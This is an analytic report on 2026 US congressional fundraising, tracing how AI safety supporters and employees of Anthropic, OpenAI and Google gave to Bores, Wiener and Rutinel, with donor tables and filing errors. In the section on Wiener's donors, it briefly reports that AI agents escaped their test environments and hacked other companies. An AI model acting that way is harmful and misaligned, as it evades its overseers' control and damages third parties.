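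Neyman expected better results from talking to people one already knew, perhaps a vote an hour, because friends are much easier to persuade than strangers. People who lived far from New York but had friends in the district could also help this way. He set up one form for people who wanted to learn how to do it well and another for those willing to organise others. A commenter added that the campaign was already training volunteers to use an app that compared their phone contacts with its list of registered voters. Another suggested spreading the appeal through effective altruist and rationalist groups in New York, and offered introductions.

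Shortly before the primary, another supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum circulated sample messages and encouraged readers to hold parties where guests would contact their New York friends together. The supporter quoted a volunteer who had spent about 90 minutes going through a contacts list and believed this had gained Bores some 17 votes. That is more than ten times Neyman's rate. However, the volunteer made the estimate before anyone had voted and had an unusually large number of friends in Manhattan.

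### Who the donors were

Employees of AI companies were the most visible group. Pho and Waldron (2026) examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They counted 45 Anthropic employees who had given directly to Bores and 34 who had given to Wiener. At OpenAI, 16 employees had given to Bores and 17 to Wiener. Four employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had also given to Wiener.

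Some of the donors were well known in the field. Jan Leike gave the maximum to both Bores and Wiener. He had left OpenAI after accusing it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and then led alignment research at Anthropic until May 2026. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, also gave the maximum to both candidates and was the first donor to a super PAC supporting Bores.

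Other donors worked at organisations closely tied to AI safety and effective altruism. Transformer found gifts to Bores and Wiener from employees of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work and Transformer's own main donor; Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control; 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good; and the Alignment Research Center. Transformer suggested that giving was so common in these circles because effective altruism encourages people to give where they think their money will do the most good, and because AI companies pay many employees enough to give away large sums, which many have pledged to do.

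The employees gave as individuals, and their organisations did not contribute to the campaigns. In April 2026 a reader of Neyman's update proposed that Coefficient Giving's political arm should give Bores $1 million. The reader thought this would help answer the accusation, common among left-wing critics of AI companies, that the AI safety movement secretly serves the industry. Another reader pointed out that such a gift would be illegal and the money could only go to a super PAC. The first reader had meant a super PAC, but later had doubts about that too, because Coefficient Giving's involvement might turn the same critics against Bores.

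Some donors gave for reasons other than those in Neyman's posts. Alex Turner, a former AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned publicly over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Turner told Mission Local that one reason for giving to Wiener was that no law requires AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. Turner wanted Congress and the public to know when powerful AI systems escape their developers' control.

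### How far the giving was coordinated

Neyman came closest to being a public organiser, but he did not claim to represent anyone. He replaced the Forum version of his October post with a link to his own blog to make clear to outsiders that he was not speaking for the effective altruism community. Donors may plan their gifts together, but each must give their own money, and ActBlue's form requires them to confirm that nobody else is supplying it.

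Both companies described the gifts as private decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company's employees donate "as private citizens" and that how they take part in politics is up to them. OpenAI did not comment on the figures, but referred Mission Local to a statement saying that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

Any company would probably say this, since companies may not give to candidates. The evidence is better for OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, was a major funder of Leading the Future. The employees who gave to Bores were therefore working against one of their bosses. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that such people can risk disagreeing with their employers because their skills are hard to replace.

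Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the same side as his employees, so their choices are weaker evidence that they acted independently. The company set up a political action committee for employee giving, AnthroPAC, but announced it only in April 2026, after employees had made most of their gifts to Bores.

The Anthropic employees' gifts look like those of a group that shared advice. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a list of political donations by the company's employees, shows 30 people giving Bores the full $7,000, about two-thirds of the Anthropic employees who gave to him. At least 26 people gave to all three candidates. Neyman's public appeals could explain much of the overlap between Bores's and Wiener's donors, but not why about three-quarters of the Anthropic employees who gave to Rutinel had also given to both of the others. Few of them can have had any connection with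 Rutinel's district. Private recommendations or conversations between colleagues seem the most likely explanation, although neither leaves a public record.

Donations from Google employees are weaker evidence of the same thing. According to Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations*, their 30 listed gifts to Bores averaged about $2,500, while 46 gifts to Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, averaged about $760. But Google is so large that some of these donors may have had no connection to AI safety.

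### The Flynn campaign of 2022

Effective altruists had tried once before to elect someone to Congress on this scale. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. He came from the movement and had never held elected office. Supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum urged readers to give him $5,800, the legal maximum at the time, mainly because he wanted to prioritise preventing pandemics.

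Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, soon overshadowed the direct gifts by spending more than $10 million to support Flynn. Flynn's rivals attacked him as an outsider backed by a billionaire. He finished second with about 18% of the vote, behind Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won about 37%.

In 2026 the donors supported sitting legislators, who had records to run on and allies outside effective altruism. Bores and Wiener had already fought for AI safety laws, so donors did not have to rely on promises. But the complaint about rich outsiders recurred. Transformer reported that when Public First supported Bores, his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires.

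## How much did Alex Bores raise directly, and from whom?

Bores's committee had raised $3.65 million by 3 June 2026, the end of its last full reporting period before the primary. About an eighth of that came from employees of five large companies that develop AI, and Anthropic's staff gave more than the staff of the other four combined. Donors' addresses suggest that Bores also had many other supporters around San Francisco, but their reasons for giving are harder to establish.

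### Receipts up to the primary

Bores entered the race on 20 October 2025 and raised $2,236,329 by the end of the year, according to the FEC. In those ten weeks he raised nearly as much as the median new House member did in the whole 2023–24 cycle ($2.4 million). Individuals gave all but $750, which came from political committees, and Bores put in none of his own money. Lasher and Schlossberg also relied almost entirely on individual donors, but Alan Pardee, an investor running for the same seat, supplied $700,000 of his $1.14 million himself.

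| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 31 December 2025 | $2.24m | $1.37m | $1.12m | none reported |
| Raised by 31 March 2026 | $2.87m | $2.07m | $2.30m | $3.23m |
| Raised by 3 June 2026 | $3.65m | $2.62m | $3.92m | $6.65m |
| In the bank on 31 December | $2.05m | $1.18m | $0.61m | none reported |
| In the bank on 31 March | $2.38m | $1.59m | $1.01m | $1.12m |
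| In the bank on 3 June | $1.79m | $1.06m | $1.26m | $0.91m |

The March figures come from Yozzo's *NY 12th District Campaign Finance Report* (2026), which summarizes the candidates' quarterly filings. The Candidate's *2026 NY-12 U.S. House Race*, an election-tracking page, has the same totals. The fourth candidate in the table, George Conway, is a lawyer and former Republican activist.

Bores raised 61% of his money before 2026. He averaged about $31,000 a day from his launch to the end of December, $7,000 a day in the first three months of 2026, and $12,000 a day from then until 3 June. Lasher and Schlossberg both raised more than he did in the first quarter of 2026, and Schlossberg raised more in that quarter than in all of 2025.

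Some of this slowdown was predictable. New campaigns usually start by asking their keenest supporters, and Neyman had urged his readers to give early. A campaign can ask smaller donors again, but anyone who has given the full $7,000 cannot give more, so a campaign that relies on such donors has to keep finding new ones.

Bores also saved most of what he raised early on. His campaign had spent $191,000 by the end of December, less than 9% of its receipts, and $490,000 by the end of March. It then spent about $1.4 million over the next nine weeks. Because he had saved early, he had more in the bank than Lasher, Schlossberg or Conway at the end of December, at the end of March and nine weeks later, even after Conway and Schlossberg had overtaken him in total receipts. But some of this money was reserved for the general election.

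### Where the donors lived

City & State compared donors' addresses in the candidates' filings through the end of 2025. Bores got 12% of his money from the district he was running in and 16% from all of Manhattan. About a quarter of his donors lived in New York State. Almost half of his money came from California, with 17% from Berkeley alone. Donors gave him about $3.10 per resident in Berkeley and about 20 cents per resident in Manhattan.

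His rivals relied much more on local donors. Lasher had raised 68% of his money in Manhattan. Bottcher, who left the race in December to run for the state Senate, had raised 62% there.

These percentages partly reflect how much Bores had raised elsewhere. He had raised more than $260,000 from addresses in the district, which City & State described as in line with his main competitors. His spokesperson, Cass, said he had raised "the second-highest aggregate amount of any candidate (currently) in the race" from Manhattan and the district, and in less time.

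The claim looks doubtful for Manhattan as a whole. Applying the percentages to each candidate's total gives about $935,000 from Manhattan for Lasher, $460,000 for Schlossberg and $360,000 for Bores, which would put Bores third. He may have been second within the district, which covers only part of Manhattan. Either way, he had a reasonable number of local donors but raised far less local money than Lasher. His opponents later used the Berkeley figures against him.

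The California money fits what is known about the AI safety donors, many of whom live in the San Francisco Bay Area. But Bores also had other networks to draw on, including current and former employees of Palantir, where he once worked. They accounted for 5% of his donations from the district.

### What AI company employees gave

Transformer, which runs an online tracker of AI-related election money, has the most detailed counts by employer. Its *NY House District 12 Primary* lists gifts to Bores from the staff of five companies. The figure for Anthropic staff matches the one Transformer reported for the end of March 2026.

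| Employer | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

These gifts total about $357,000, or 12% of what Bores had raised by the end of March. There are more contributions than donors because a $7,000 gift normally appears in the filings as two contributions of $3,500.

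Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave to many candidates besides Bores. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had given candidates $880,000 in 302 contributions, according to Transformer, and roughly a fifth of the money went to Bores. OpenAI's staff had given more than $300,000 in 162 contributions, also with about a fifth going to him. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work in areas related to AI safety.

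Later counts are higher. Mission Local, using filings up to June, found that Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and OpenAI employees $86,000. In October 2026, Transformer's list for Anthropic showed $263,000.

### Why the Anthropic totals differ

Published totals for contributions from Anthropic employees range from $186,000 to $263,000. All the totals come from the same official filings, but they differ mainly because they cover different periods. The lower total covers 56 contributions and the higher one 80, so employees gave another $77,000 in 24 contributions after the end of March.

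The later list gives the amount contributed under each of its 47 names, and these add up to exactly $263,000. Thirty people gave the maximum, for a combined $210,000, or 80% of the total. Another 14 gave $3,500 each, and the remaining three gave $4,000 between them.

Mission Local counted 45 employees rather than 47, and $9,000 less in contributions. Its figures also run to June, so the totals probably differ because it matched donors to the company differently. Donors do not all write their employer's name the same way on the form, so anyone counting employees has to decide which spellings refer to the same company and how to treat people who have changed jobs.

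Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that a program collects new FEC filings every six hours and groups the different versions of a company's name under one label. ActBlue and the campaign both report each gift made through ActBlue, so adding up every entry would count the money twice. To avoid this, the tracker follows each gift to the campaign that finally receives it. When a committee corrects an earlier report, the tracker replaces the old version with the new one.

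Some errors remain. Transformer found that filings listed one donor as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of contributions to various campaigns, although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. Correcting the employer would move the money from OpenAI's total to Anthropic's without changing the overall total from AI company employees.

The Transformer list has separate rows for "Daniel Ziegler" ($240,000) and "Ziegler Daniel" ($550,000), both giving to the same super PAC. Counting one person as two doesn't change the total, but it makes the number of donors too high and the average per donor too low.

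The Google figure probably contains an error that affects the total. The Transformer's list, *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations*, shows one person giving Bores $14,000 in four contributions, twice the legal maximum. Either the list counts a $7,000 gift twice, or the donor exceeded the limit and the list omits any refund. With this person's gifts capped at $7,000, Google employees gave at most $66,800. The list has 18 donors, eight of whom gave $7,000 or more.

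The lists also leave out small donors, whom campaigns don't have to name. This omission has little effect on the count of donors at Anthropic, where the median contribution to a campaign was $3,500, according to Transformer.

### Refunds after the primary

Bores had raised $3.65 million by 3 June, but he could not use all of it to win the primary. Some of it was contributed for the general election, and his campaign had to refund or reassign that money after he lost.

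Part of the difference can be estimated from the lists of employees. Anything a donor gave above the $3,500 primary limit must have been for the general election. The 30 Anthropic employees who gave $7,000 each therefore gave a total of $105,000 for the general election. At OpenAI, 16 people gave a total of $86,000, of which at most $56,000 could have been for the primary.

| Employer | Total given | For the general election, at least | For the primary, at most |
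|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $263,000 | $105,000 | $158,000 |
| OpenAI | $86,000 | $30,000 | $56,000 |
| Google | $66,800 | $28,000 | $38,800 |
| All three | $415,800 | $163,000 | $252,800 |

At least 39% of the money from these three companies' employees was therefore for the general election, which Bores did not reach. If all his donors had given the same way, about $1.4 million of the $3.65 million would have been for the general election and about $2.2 million for the primary. The true general-election share was probably smaller, because AI company employees were unusually likely to give the maximum. But the $163,000 in the table is a minimum and covers only three employers. The net total up to 3 June was probably between $2.2 million and $3.5 million.

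Bores had $1.79 million in the bank on 3 June. Depending on how much of that was general-election money, he could have spent between $350,000 and $1.6 million of it in the last three weeks of the primary, not counting new contributions. Lasher could keep his general-election money because he won, and he had raised $3.44 million in total by the end of September.

Lists of contributions can miss refunds because committees report refunds with their spending, separately from the money they receive. In October, after the August deadline for refunds, the Transformer list still showed 30 Anthropic employees giving Bores $7,000 each. The list is a good record of how much they were willing to give, but it overstates how much of their money could help him in the primary.

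### How much came from AI safety donors

Employees of five AI companies gave Bores about $455,000. That is 12% of everything he had raised by 3 June, the same share as at the end of March. The total combines the later figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, the corrected figure for Google, and the earlier figures for Microsoft and Meta. The calculation is approximate because the five figures have different cut-off dates and some of the gifts may have arrived after 3 June.

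The share from AI safety donors may differ from that 12%. Some of these employees, especially at Google, Microsoft and Meta, may have had other reasons to give. More importantly, people who work elsewhere can also care about AI safety.

The California figures suggest that there were many such people. Bores raised roughly $1.1 million from California in 2025, almost half of his total for the year. Employees of the five companies had given only about a third of that amount by March, and some of their gifts may have come from other states or after December. At least $700,000 must therefore have come from Californians who worked for someone else or had no employer.

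Some of them probably worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which are both based in Berkeley. Donors in Berkeley gave about $380,000 in 2025, more than the employees of all five companies had given by the end of March. Transformer did not publish totals for the AI safety organisations it named, so it is unclear how much of the Berkeley money came from people who work on AI safety.

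The forms reveal little, as a filing from just before the primary shows. In the last weeks before an election, a campaign must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. Alex Bores for NY's *48-Hour Notice of Contributions/Loans Received* (2026), filed on 9 June, lists 12 contributions from 11 people, all received on 7 June and totaling $27,200. The donors included a software engineer at a trading firm, a professor at a design school, a museum educator in Oregon, a scientist in Massachusetts and someone who worked in climate finance.

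None of the 11 named a large AI company as their employer. One was a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and gave $4,000 in two contributions. An interest in AI policy seems a likely motive for the analyst. The other ten may have given because of AI, animal welfare, Bores's plans to limit presidential power, or a friend's recommendation.

The occupation column sometimes helps identify AI safety donors. One of the Anthropic donors wrote "AI safety researcher", but most put something like "software engineer" or "member of technical staff", which could describe almost anyone at a technology company. The campaign could also count the gifts made through Neyman's links, but its FEC reports don't include those numbers. Based on the public filings, AI safety donors could have supplied anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of Bores's money.

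## How much did Scott Wiener raise directly, and from whom?

Wiener's committee had raised more than $4.5 million by the end of June 2026, according to JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi*. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave about 8% of what he raised and 11% of what Bores raised. Most of that difference disappears if we count only money raised after each man announced his campaign, because Wiener had been collecting money for a House race since 2023.

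### Receipts from 2023 onwards

Wiener planned to run when Pelosi retired. He set up an exploratory committee, which lets a politician test support before announcing a campaign, and it took in $834,147 between March and June 2023, according to ProPublica. In June 2025 he filed papers to run for the seat in 2028, and at the start of July he had more than $867,000 in the bank, EDGE Media Network's *Political Notebook* reported. The size of the crowd at Chakrabarti's campaign launch "spooked" him into running two years sooner, according to Mission Local.

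Wiener then raised $1,754,646 in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 99% of it from individuals, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in California's 11th Congressional District*. That brought his total to $2.78 million, according to a news report reposted on a political forum in *CA-11* (RandySF, 2026), so he had raised about $1 million before October.

| | Wiener | Chakrabarti | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
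| Raised in October–December 2025 | $1.75m | $0.82m | $0.17m |
| Total by 31 March 2026 | $3.52m | $5.18m | $0.46m |
| Total by 30 June 2026 | $4.5m | lost the primary | $1.1m |
| In the bank on 31 December | $2.27m | $0.11m | $0.12m |
| In the bank on 30 June | $1.2m | lost the primary | $0.36m |

The March totals come from The Candidate's *2026 CA-11 U.S. House Race*. CalMatters (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for Wiener, $3.43 million, probably because it leaves out transfers from candidates' earlier committees.

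Chakrabarti, who made his fortune at the payments company Stripe, had put in $4.8 million of his own money by the end of March, or 93% of his total, according to Mission Local (2026). Other people had given him about $360,000, in some 13,000 contributions. Wiener had raised almost ten times as much from individuals. Chakrabarti spent at least $8.8 million on the primary and came third.

Like Bores, Wiener raised money fastest at the start of his campaign. He raised about $740,000 in the first three months of 2026 and roughly $1 million in the next three. Chan entered the race in November 2025 and raised little until Pelosi endorsed her about two weeks before the primary. According to Mission Local (2026), Wiener raised $571,000 between 14 May and 30 June, while Chan raised $441,000, more than twice her total for the previous reporting period.

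Gilman and Zhou (2026) reported in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* that Chan then raised more than Wiener from July to September, which cut his overall lead to about $3 million and left the two with equal amounts in the bank. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) suggested in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that $3 million might be more than Chan's whole campaign had raised. If so, Wiener had raised less than about $6 million by the end of September. At his average pace for the first half of the year, he would have raised about $5.4 million by then. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, put the total spent to elect him, from all sources, at $18 million or more, so most of that money did not go through his committee.

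### What AI company employees gave

The counts for the three companies are from different dates. The Anthropic figure comes from Transformer's list as of October 2026, and the Google figure from its list as of early June. The OpenAI figure and the number of Anthropic donors come from Mission Local, which used filings up to June.

| Employer | Donors to Wiener | Given to Wiener | Given to Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
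| Anthropic | 34 | $202,199 | $263,000 |
| OpenAI | 17 | $93,000 | $86,000 |
| Google | 28 | $73,151 | $66,800 |
| All three | 79 | $368,350 | $415,800 |

The Google total in the table is $7,000 lower than the $80,151 on Transformer's list. The list has separate rows for "Alexander Turner" and "Alex Turner", each showing $7,000 to Wiener. They are probably the same person, so the table counts only one.

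The same problem probably affects the count for Google DeepMind. Mission Local attributes at least half of about $19,000 from four employees to Alex Turner, the former DeepMind safety researcher, but $9,500 is more than one person may give. Capping Turner's gifts at the legal limit brings the total for the four to about $12,000.

Turner wants a federal duty to report cybersecurity incidents, which fits Wiener's record, since SB 53 created a similar duty in California. Turner told Mission Local that most voters have more pressing worries, such as food and car payments, and that an attack on a company called Hugging Face "sounds kind of silly" to them. Turner said this after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies. Those attacks cannot have prompted the gifts, which were already on Transformer's list in early June, before the attacks and before Turner's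 public resignation in July. Turner may already have been worried about something similar, though.

According to the campaign, 5,320 people had given to Wiener by the end of June. The 79 donors made up about 1.5% of that group but supplied about 8% of his money, because many gave the maximum.

### How this compares with Bores

Employees of the same three companies gave Bores 11% of the $3.65 million he had raised by 3 June. Bores only started raising money in October 2025, while Wiener's $4.5 million included about $1 million from before then. Without that earlier money, the AI employees' share of Wiener's receipts rises to almost 11%. That share may be a little lower, because some of the employees could have given before Wiener announced. By this measure, Wiener's campaign relied on AI company employees about as much as Bores's did.

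Bores received more from employees of the three AI companies, but Wiener probably had more of their money to spend. At most $252,800 of their gifts to Bores was for the primary, the only election he reached. Wiener went on to the general election, so he could use the whole $368,350 they gave him.

AI safety donors who worked elsewhere may account for a larger difference. Almost half of Bores's money in 2025 came from California, where he had no constituents, and AI safety is a likely reason for much of it. Addresses are less useful for identifying Wiener's AI safety donors, because Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco and many AI safety researchers live in the city or across the bay. Some would have voted for him anyway. A software engineer in San Francisco who gave him $3,500 could have been an AI safety donor, a supporter of new housing or a constituent who had known him for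 years.

### Who else gave

Mission Local found that Wiener received more than 800 contributions of over $3,000 each between 2023 and 2025. Those add up to at least $2.4 million, or 86% of what he had raised by the end of 2025. Even if employees of the three AI companies had made all their contributions by then, about $2 million of that must have come from other people.

The 2023 money is the best evidence that many of Wiener's donors had reasons other than AI safety to support him. His exploratory committee collected its $834,147 before he had proposed any AI safety law, so those donors cannot have been rewarding him for one. They could judge him by his long career in San Francisco. Before he joined the state Senate, he represented District 8 on the city's Board of Supervisors, and he had lived for nearly 20 years in the Castro, the centre of the city's gay community. His official biography,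 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Former Supervisor Scott Wiener*, lists housing first among his priorities for the city.

The property industry clearly preferred Wiener but gave him less than one might expect. He had received over $123,000 from people in real estate, according to The Real Deal's *The real estate industry picks its candidate in CA-11* (May 2026). That is about 3.5% of what he had raised by the end of March, and well below what Anthropic's employees gave. However, his housing laws also appealed to people outside the industry, such as renters who want more homes built, and a donor's employer and occupation would not reveal that motive.

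LGBTQ rights probably mattered to some donors too. In late June 2026, people at the San Francisco Trans March confronted Wiener, who is gay, and made him leave. The dispute seems to have been about Gaza, since JNS reports that participants at a Pride event that month told him he had "been terrible on Gaza". Over the next four days, 1,070 people gave him more than $127,600, according to his campaign. This was over a fifth of what he raised between mid-May and the end of June, and more than OpenAI's employees had given him. The average gift was about $120, compared with an average of about $4,700 per donor at the three AI companies. People who gave after the march may have been defending a gay politician, his views on Israel or his right to attend, but AI is unlikely to explain the sudden increase.

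Some of his wealthy backers in technology also seem to have been more interested in city politics. Chris Larsen, Garry Tan, Jeremy Liew and Jeremy Stoppelman all supported Wiener. Mission Local reported that they had spent heavily against progressives in San Francisco and had funded Abundant Future, a super PAC that attacked Chakrabarti. A columnist at 48 Hills (2026), a local news site critical of Wiener, predicted that he would attract more corporate money than Chan, and far more money from donors who also support Trump. The prediction covered outside groups as well as his own committee.

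Eight of the 28 Google employees who donated to Wiener gave the full $7,000, but 18 gave less than $1,200. The median was $875, compared with $3,000 among Google employees who donated to Bores. A likely reason is that Wiener had more supporters at Google who lived in San Francisco and gave modest amounts to a politician they already knew. If so, the employer totals overstate how much AI safety donors at Google gave Wiener.

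The 2023 contributions, the real estate money and the gifts after the Trans March come to about $1.1 million, or almost a quarter of Wiener's receipts up to June. A few donors may appear in more than one group, but the total is still around three times what the AI company employees gave, and much of it came from people who had no obvious reason to support Bores. This is better evidence than the small difference between 8% and 11% that Wiener depended less on AI safety donors.

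### Why donors gave $7,000 instead of $3,500

In late April 2026, Neyman advised donors to give $3,500 to Bores and $7,000 to Wiener. His *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* attributed the difference to California's top-two primary, under which Wiener was likely to face another Democrat in November. At the time, that opponent might still have been Chakrabarti, who is wealthy.

The general election turned out to be competitive. Wiener won 40.7% of the primary vote and Chan 29.7%. By late July, he led by only 45% to 40% in a Lake Research Partners poll reported in *Chan Gains Momentum, Trails Closely Behind Wiener In Race For Congress* (Maxwell, 2026). Chan's campaign had commissioned the poll, and campaigns tend to publish the polls that suit them. But Chan was also getting help from Pelosi, who hosted a fundraiser for her in early July that brought in over $100,000, according to Chan's campaign,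 and from Chakrabarti, who redirected his former campaign staff to work for her.

Anthropic employees' donations fit Neyman's advice. About 25 of the 34 who gave to Wiener, or roughly three-quarters, gave the full $7,000, compared with just under two-thirds of those who gave to Bores. Only four gave Wiener exactly $3,500, while 14 gave Bores that amount. The numbers are small, and some donors may have worked out for themselves which candidate would need money in November.

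Donors who had given the maximum could not give more when the race tightened. The total from Anthropic's employees hardly changed, from about $197,000 in Mission Local's June count to $202,199 in Transformer's October count. In October, an outside group, Public First Action, reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener, about 15 times what Anthropic's employees had given his campaign directly.

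## Did the same donors support other authors of state AI bills?

Many of the AI company employees who supported Bores and Wiener also gave to Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Anthropic employees gave him $191,863, and 92% of that came from people who also gave to Bores or Wiener. But he started raising money much earlier than Bores, mostly from other donors, so AI company employees supplied a smaller share of his total.

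### Rutinel's receipts and results

Rutinel entered the race in January 2025, according to News From The States, nine months before Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns. By the end of June 2025 he had raised $1.6 million, about $1.2 million of it in the first three months. Axios' *Evans, Rutinel lead fundraising in Colorado's 8th District race* (2025) reported that his total was almost as much as the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, had raised that year.

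| | Rutinel | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.6m | $0.45m |
| July–December 2025 | $0.93m | $0.76m |
| January–March 2026 | $0.95m | $0.57m |
| April 2026 to the primary | about $0.85m | about $0.4m |
| Total | about $4.3m | about $2.2m |

Individuals gave Rutinel nearly 99% of the money he raised in 2025, and PACs gave him $23,150. Shannon Bird, his main rival for the Democratic nomination, joined the race only in May 2025. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the FEC totals for the year minus the mid-year totals. Kiowa County Press (2026) reported the next quarter's figures, and those for the last period are estimates based on what each candidate had raised by the primary.

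Rutinel won the primary on 30 June 2026. With counting still under way that night, he had 61% of the vote, Bird had 34% and Evan Munsing, a military veteran, had 5%, according to CPR News (2026). Rutinel had spent more than $3.7 million to win the primary and had a little over $600,000 left, according to KUNC's *Democratic nominees for Congress in Colorado outraise Republican rivals* (2026), while Evans had about $5 million.

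Rutinel still beat Evans in November. The Associated Press called the race at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time on election night, less than three hours after the polls closed in Colorado. Doerfler (2026), in *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*, described the result as an upset. Democrats also won every statewide office and unseated another House Republican, Lauren Boebert, according to Focal News' *Colorado Certifies 2026 Election* (2026).

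### What AI company employees gave him

Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given Rutinel's campaign $265,000 by late June, according to Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026). That is about 6% of his receipts up to the primary, half the share of Bores' receipts that came from AI company employees.

Most of the money came from Anthropic employees. Transformer lists 68 contributions from 40 of them. Fifteen Google employees gave $41,750 in 19 contributions. That leaves roughly $31,000 from OpenAI and Meta employees combined, though the three counts have slightly different dates. OpenAI employees alone had given Bores $86,000.

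Twenty of Rutinel's 40 Anthropic donors gave the full $7,000, compared with 30 of Bores's 47. Rutinel's donors also seem to have been in less of a hurry, since about half of those who gave the maximum did so in instalments, while each of Bores's 30 maximum gifts appears in a single report. Neyman had given Bores's donors a strong reason to give everything on launch day, and Rutinel had no similar appeal.

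Rutinel received at least $70,000 of his $191,863 in Anthropic money after March 2026. At the end of that month, Bores and Wiener had received the most of any candidates from Anthropic's staff, according to Transformer, and Wiener's total was a little over $110,000, so Rutinel's must have been lower. At least $74,600 of Rutinel's money was for the general election, because it exceeded what the donors could give for the primary.

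The local press covered outside groups more than these gifts. Six days before the primary, Axios described Rutinel as one of the tech industry's best-funded candidates in the country. Its story was mainly about the $5.5 million that groups tied to tech leaders had spent on television advertising, and it mentioned the employees' $265,000 in one sentence. Bird answered, "Our district isn't for sale." Rutinel's campaign did not respond to Axios.

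The article linked the money to Rutinel's support for regulating AI, though the headline's reference to "AI leaders" could easily suggest that the industry was buying a friendly congressman. It also noted that Bird had opposed Colorado's 2024 AI law because she thought it went too far and would stifle innovation. In national coverage, The Information gave a different impression of the scale, writing that Rutinel had "just $1 million" in AI super PAC money. The two outlets were evidently counting different groups.

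News coverage after the vote barely mentioned AI. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Rutinel had argued that a Latino should represent the district, where about 40% of residents are Latino. It mentioned AI only to explain that one outside donor, the investor Chris Larsen, supports regulating it. CPR News focused on whether Rutinel could beat Evans and on the unease among Bird's centrist supporters, and did not mention the tech money.

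### How many donors gave to more than one candidate

The counts below show how many people at Anthropic and Google gave to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, based on Transformer's lists. Different versions of a name count as one person, and the dollar totals exclude gifts that appear to be counted twice in the lists.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to all three | 26 | 4 |
| Gave to two | 9 | 6 |
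| Gave to one | 30 | 37 |
| Total donors | 65 | 47 |
| Share of the money from people who gave to two or three | 85% | 71% |

Of 111 people, 31 gave to all three candidates and another 14 gave to two. The true overlap could be slightly larger, since campaigns do not have to name their smallest donors. One name appears on both lists, probably because the donor changed jobs, and is counted once here.

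Anthropic's staff gave the three candidates about $657,000, most of it from a small group. The 26 people who gave to all three candidates supplied $465,600. Twelve of them gave each candidate the maximum, or $21,000 per person across the three campaigns. Those twelve gave $252,000 in total, more than a third of the money from Anthropic employees.

Rutinel depended the most on Anthropic employees who gave to more than one of the three candidates. Of his 40 Anthropic donors, 32 also gave to Bores, Wiener or both, and the other eight gave him only $15,763 in total. Bores received $75,500 from 15 Anthropic donors who gave to neither Rutinel nor Wiener.

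Most of the Google donors, 37 in all, gave to only one candidate. Twenty of them chose Wiener, which fits the idea that many of his donors there were San Franciscans supporting a local politician. The ten who gave to two or three campaigns gave much more, averaging nearly $13,000 each across the three. Transformer doesn't record their motives, but their giving looks much more like the Anthropic donors' than their colleagues'.

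The size of the overlap is good evidence that these donors had a common purpose, because Rutinel, Bores and Wiener were running in distant states and had little in common besides their party and their work on AI. However, many people in AI safety also care about animal welfare, and Rutinel had a record on that too, so the overlap doesn't show whether donors chose him for his work on AI, animal welfare or both.

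### What a swing seat changes

Neyman's estimates for Bores assumed that whoever won the primary would get the seat, but winning the primary didn't assure the seat in Colorado's 8th District. A Democrat won the district by 48.4% to 47.7% in 2022, and Evans won it by 49.0% to 48.2% in 2024. In July 2026 the main election forecasters rated the race a toss-up, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Gabe Evans (R) and Manny Rutinel (D) are running* (2026).

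This made a primary donation less valuable. If the Democratic nominee had an even chance of winning in November, raising Rutinel's chance of winning the primary by one percentage point would raise his chance of reaching the House by only half a point. In Bores's district, the same increase would have been worth almost a full point.

Donating for the November election had a different drawback, because many others also wanted to fund the race. According to a Politico reporter quoted by Ballotpedia, the Democrats' main House super PAC had already reserved millions of dollars in advertising. On the Republican side, PACs and other committees gave Evans $880,877 in 2025, or 29% of his receipts. About 200 PACs gave to him in the first half of that year, including those of the National Association of Realtors and more than a dozen oil and gas companies, according to News From The States.

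With so much advertising, each additional dollar wins fewer votes. One of Neyman's readers guessed that winning a vote in a November contest costs $2,500. At that rate, a $3,500 gift would win Rutinel one or two votes. But Rutinel had so little money left after the primary that early gifts for the general election may have won more votes than that guess implies.

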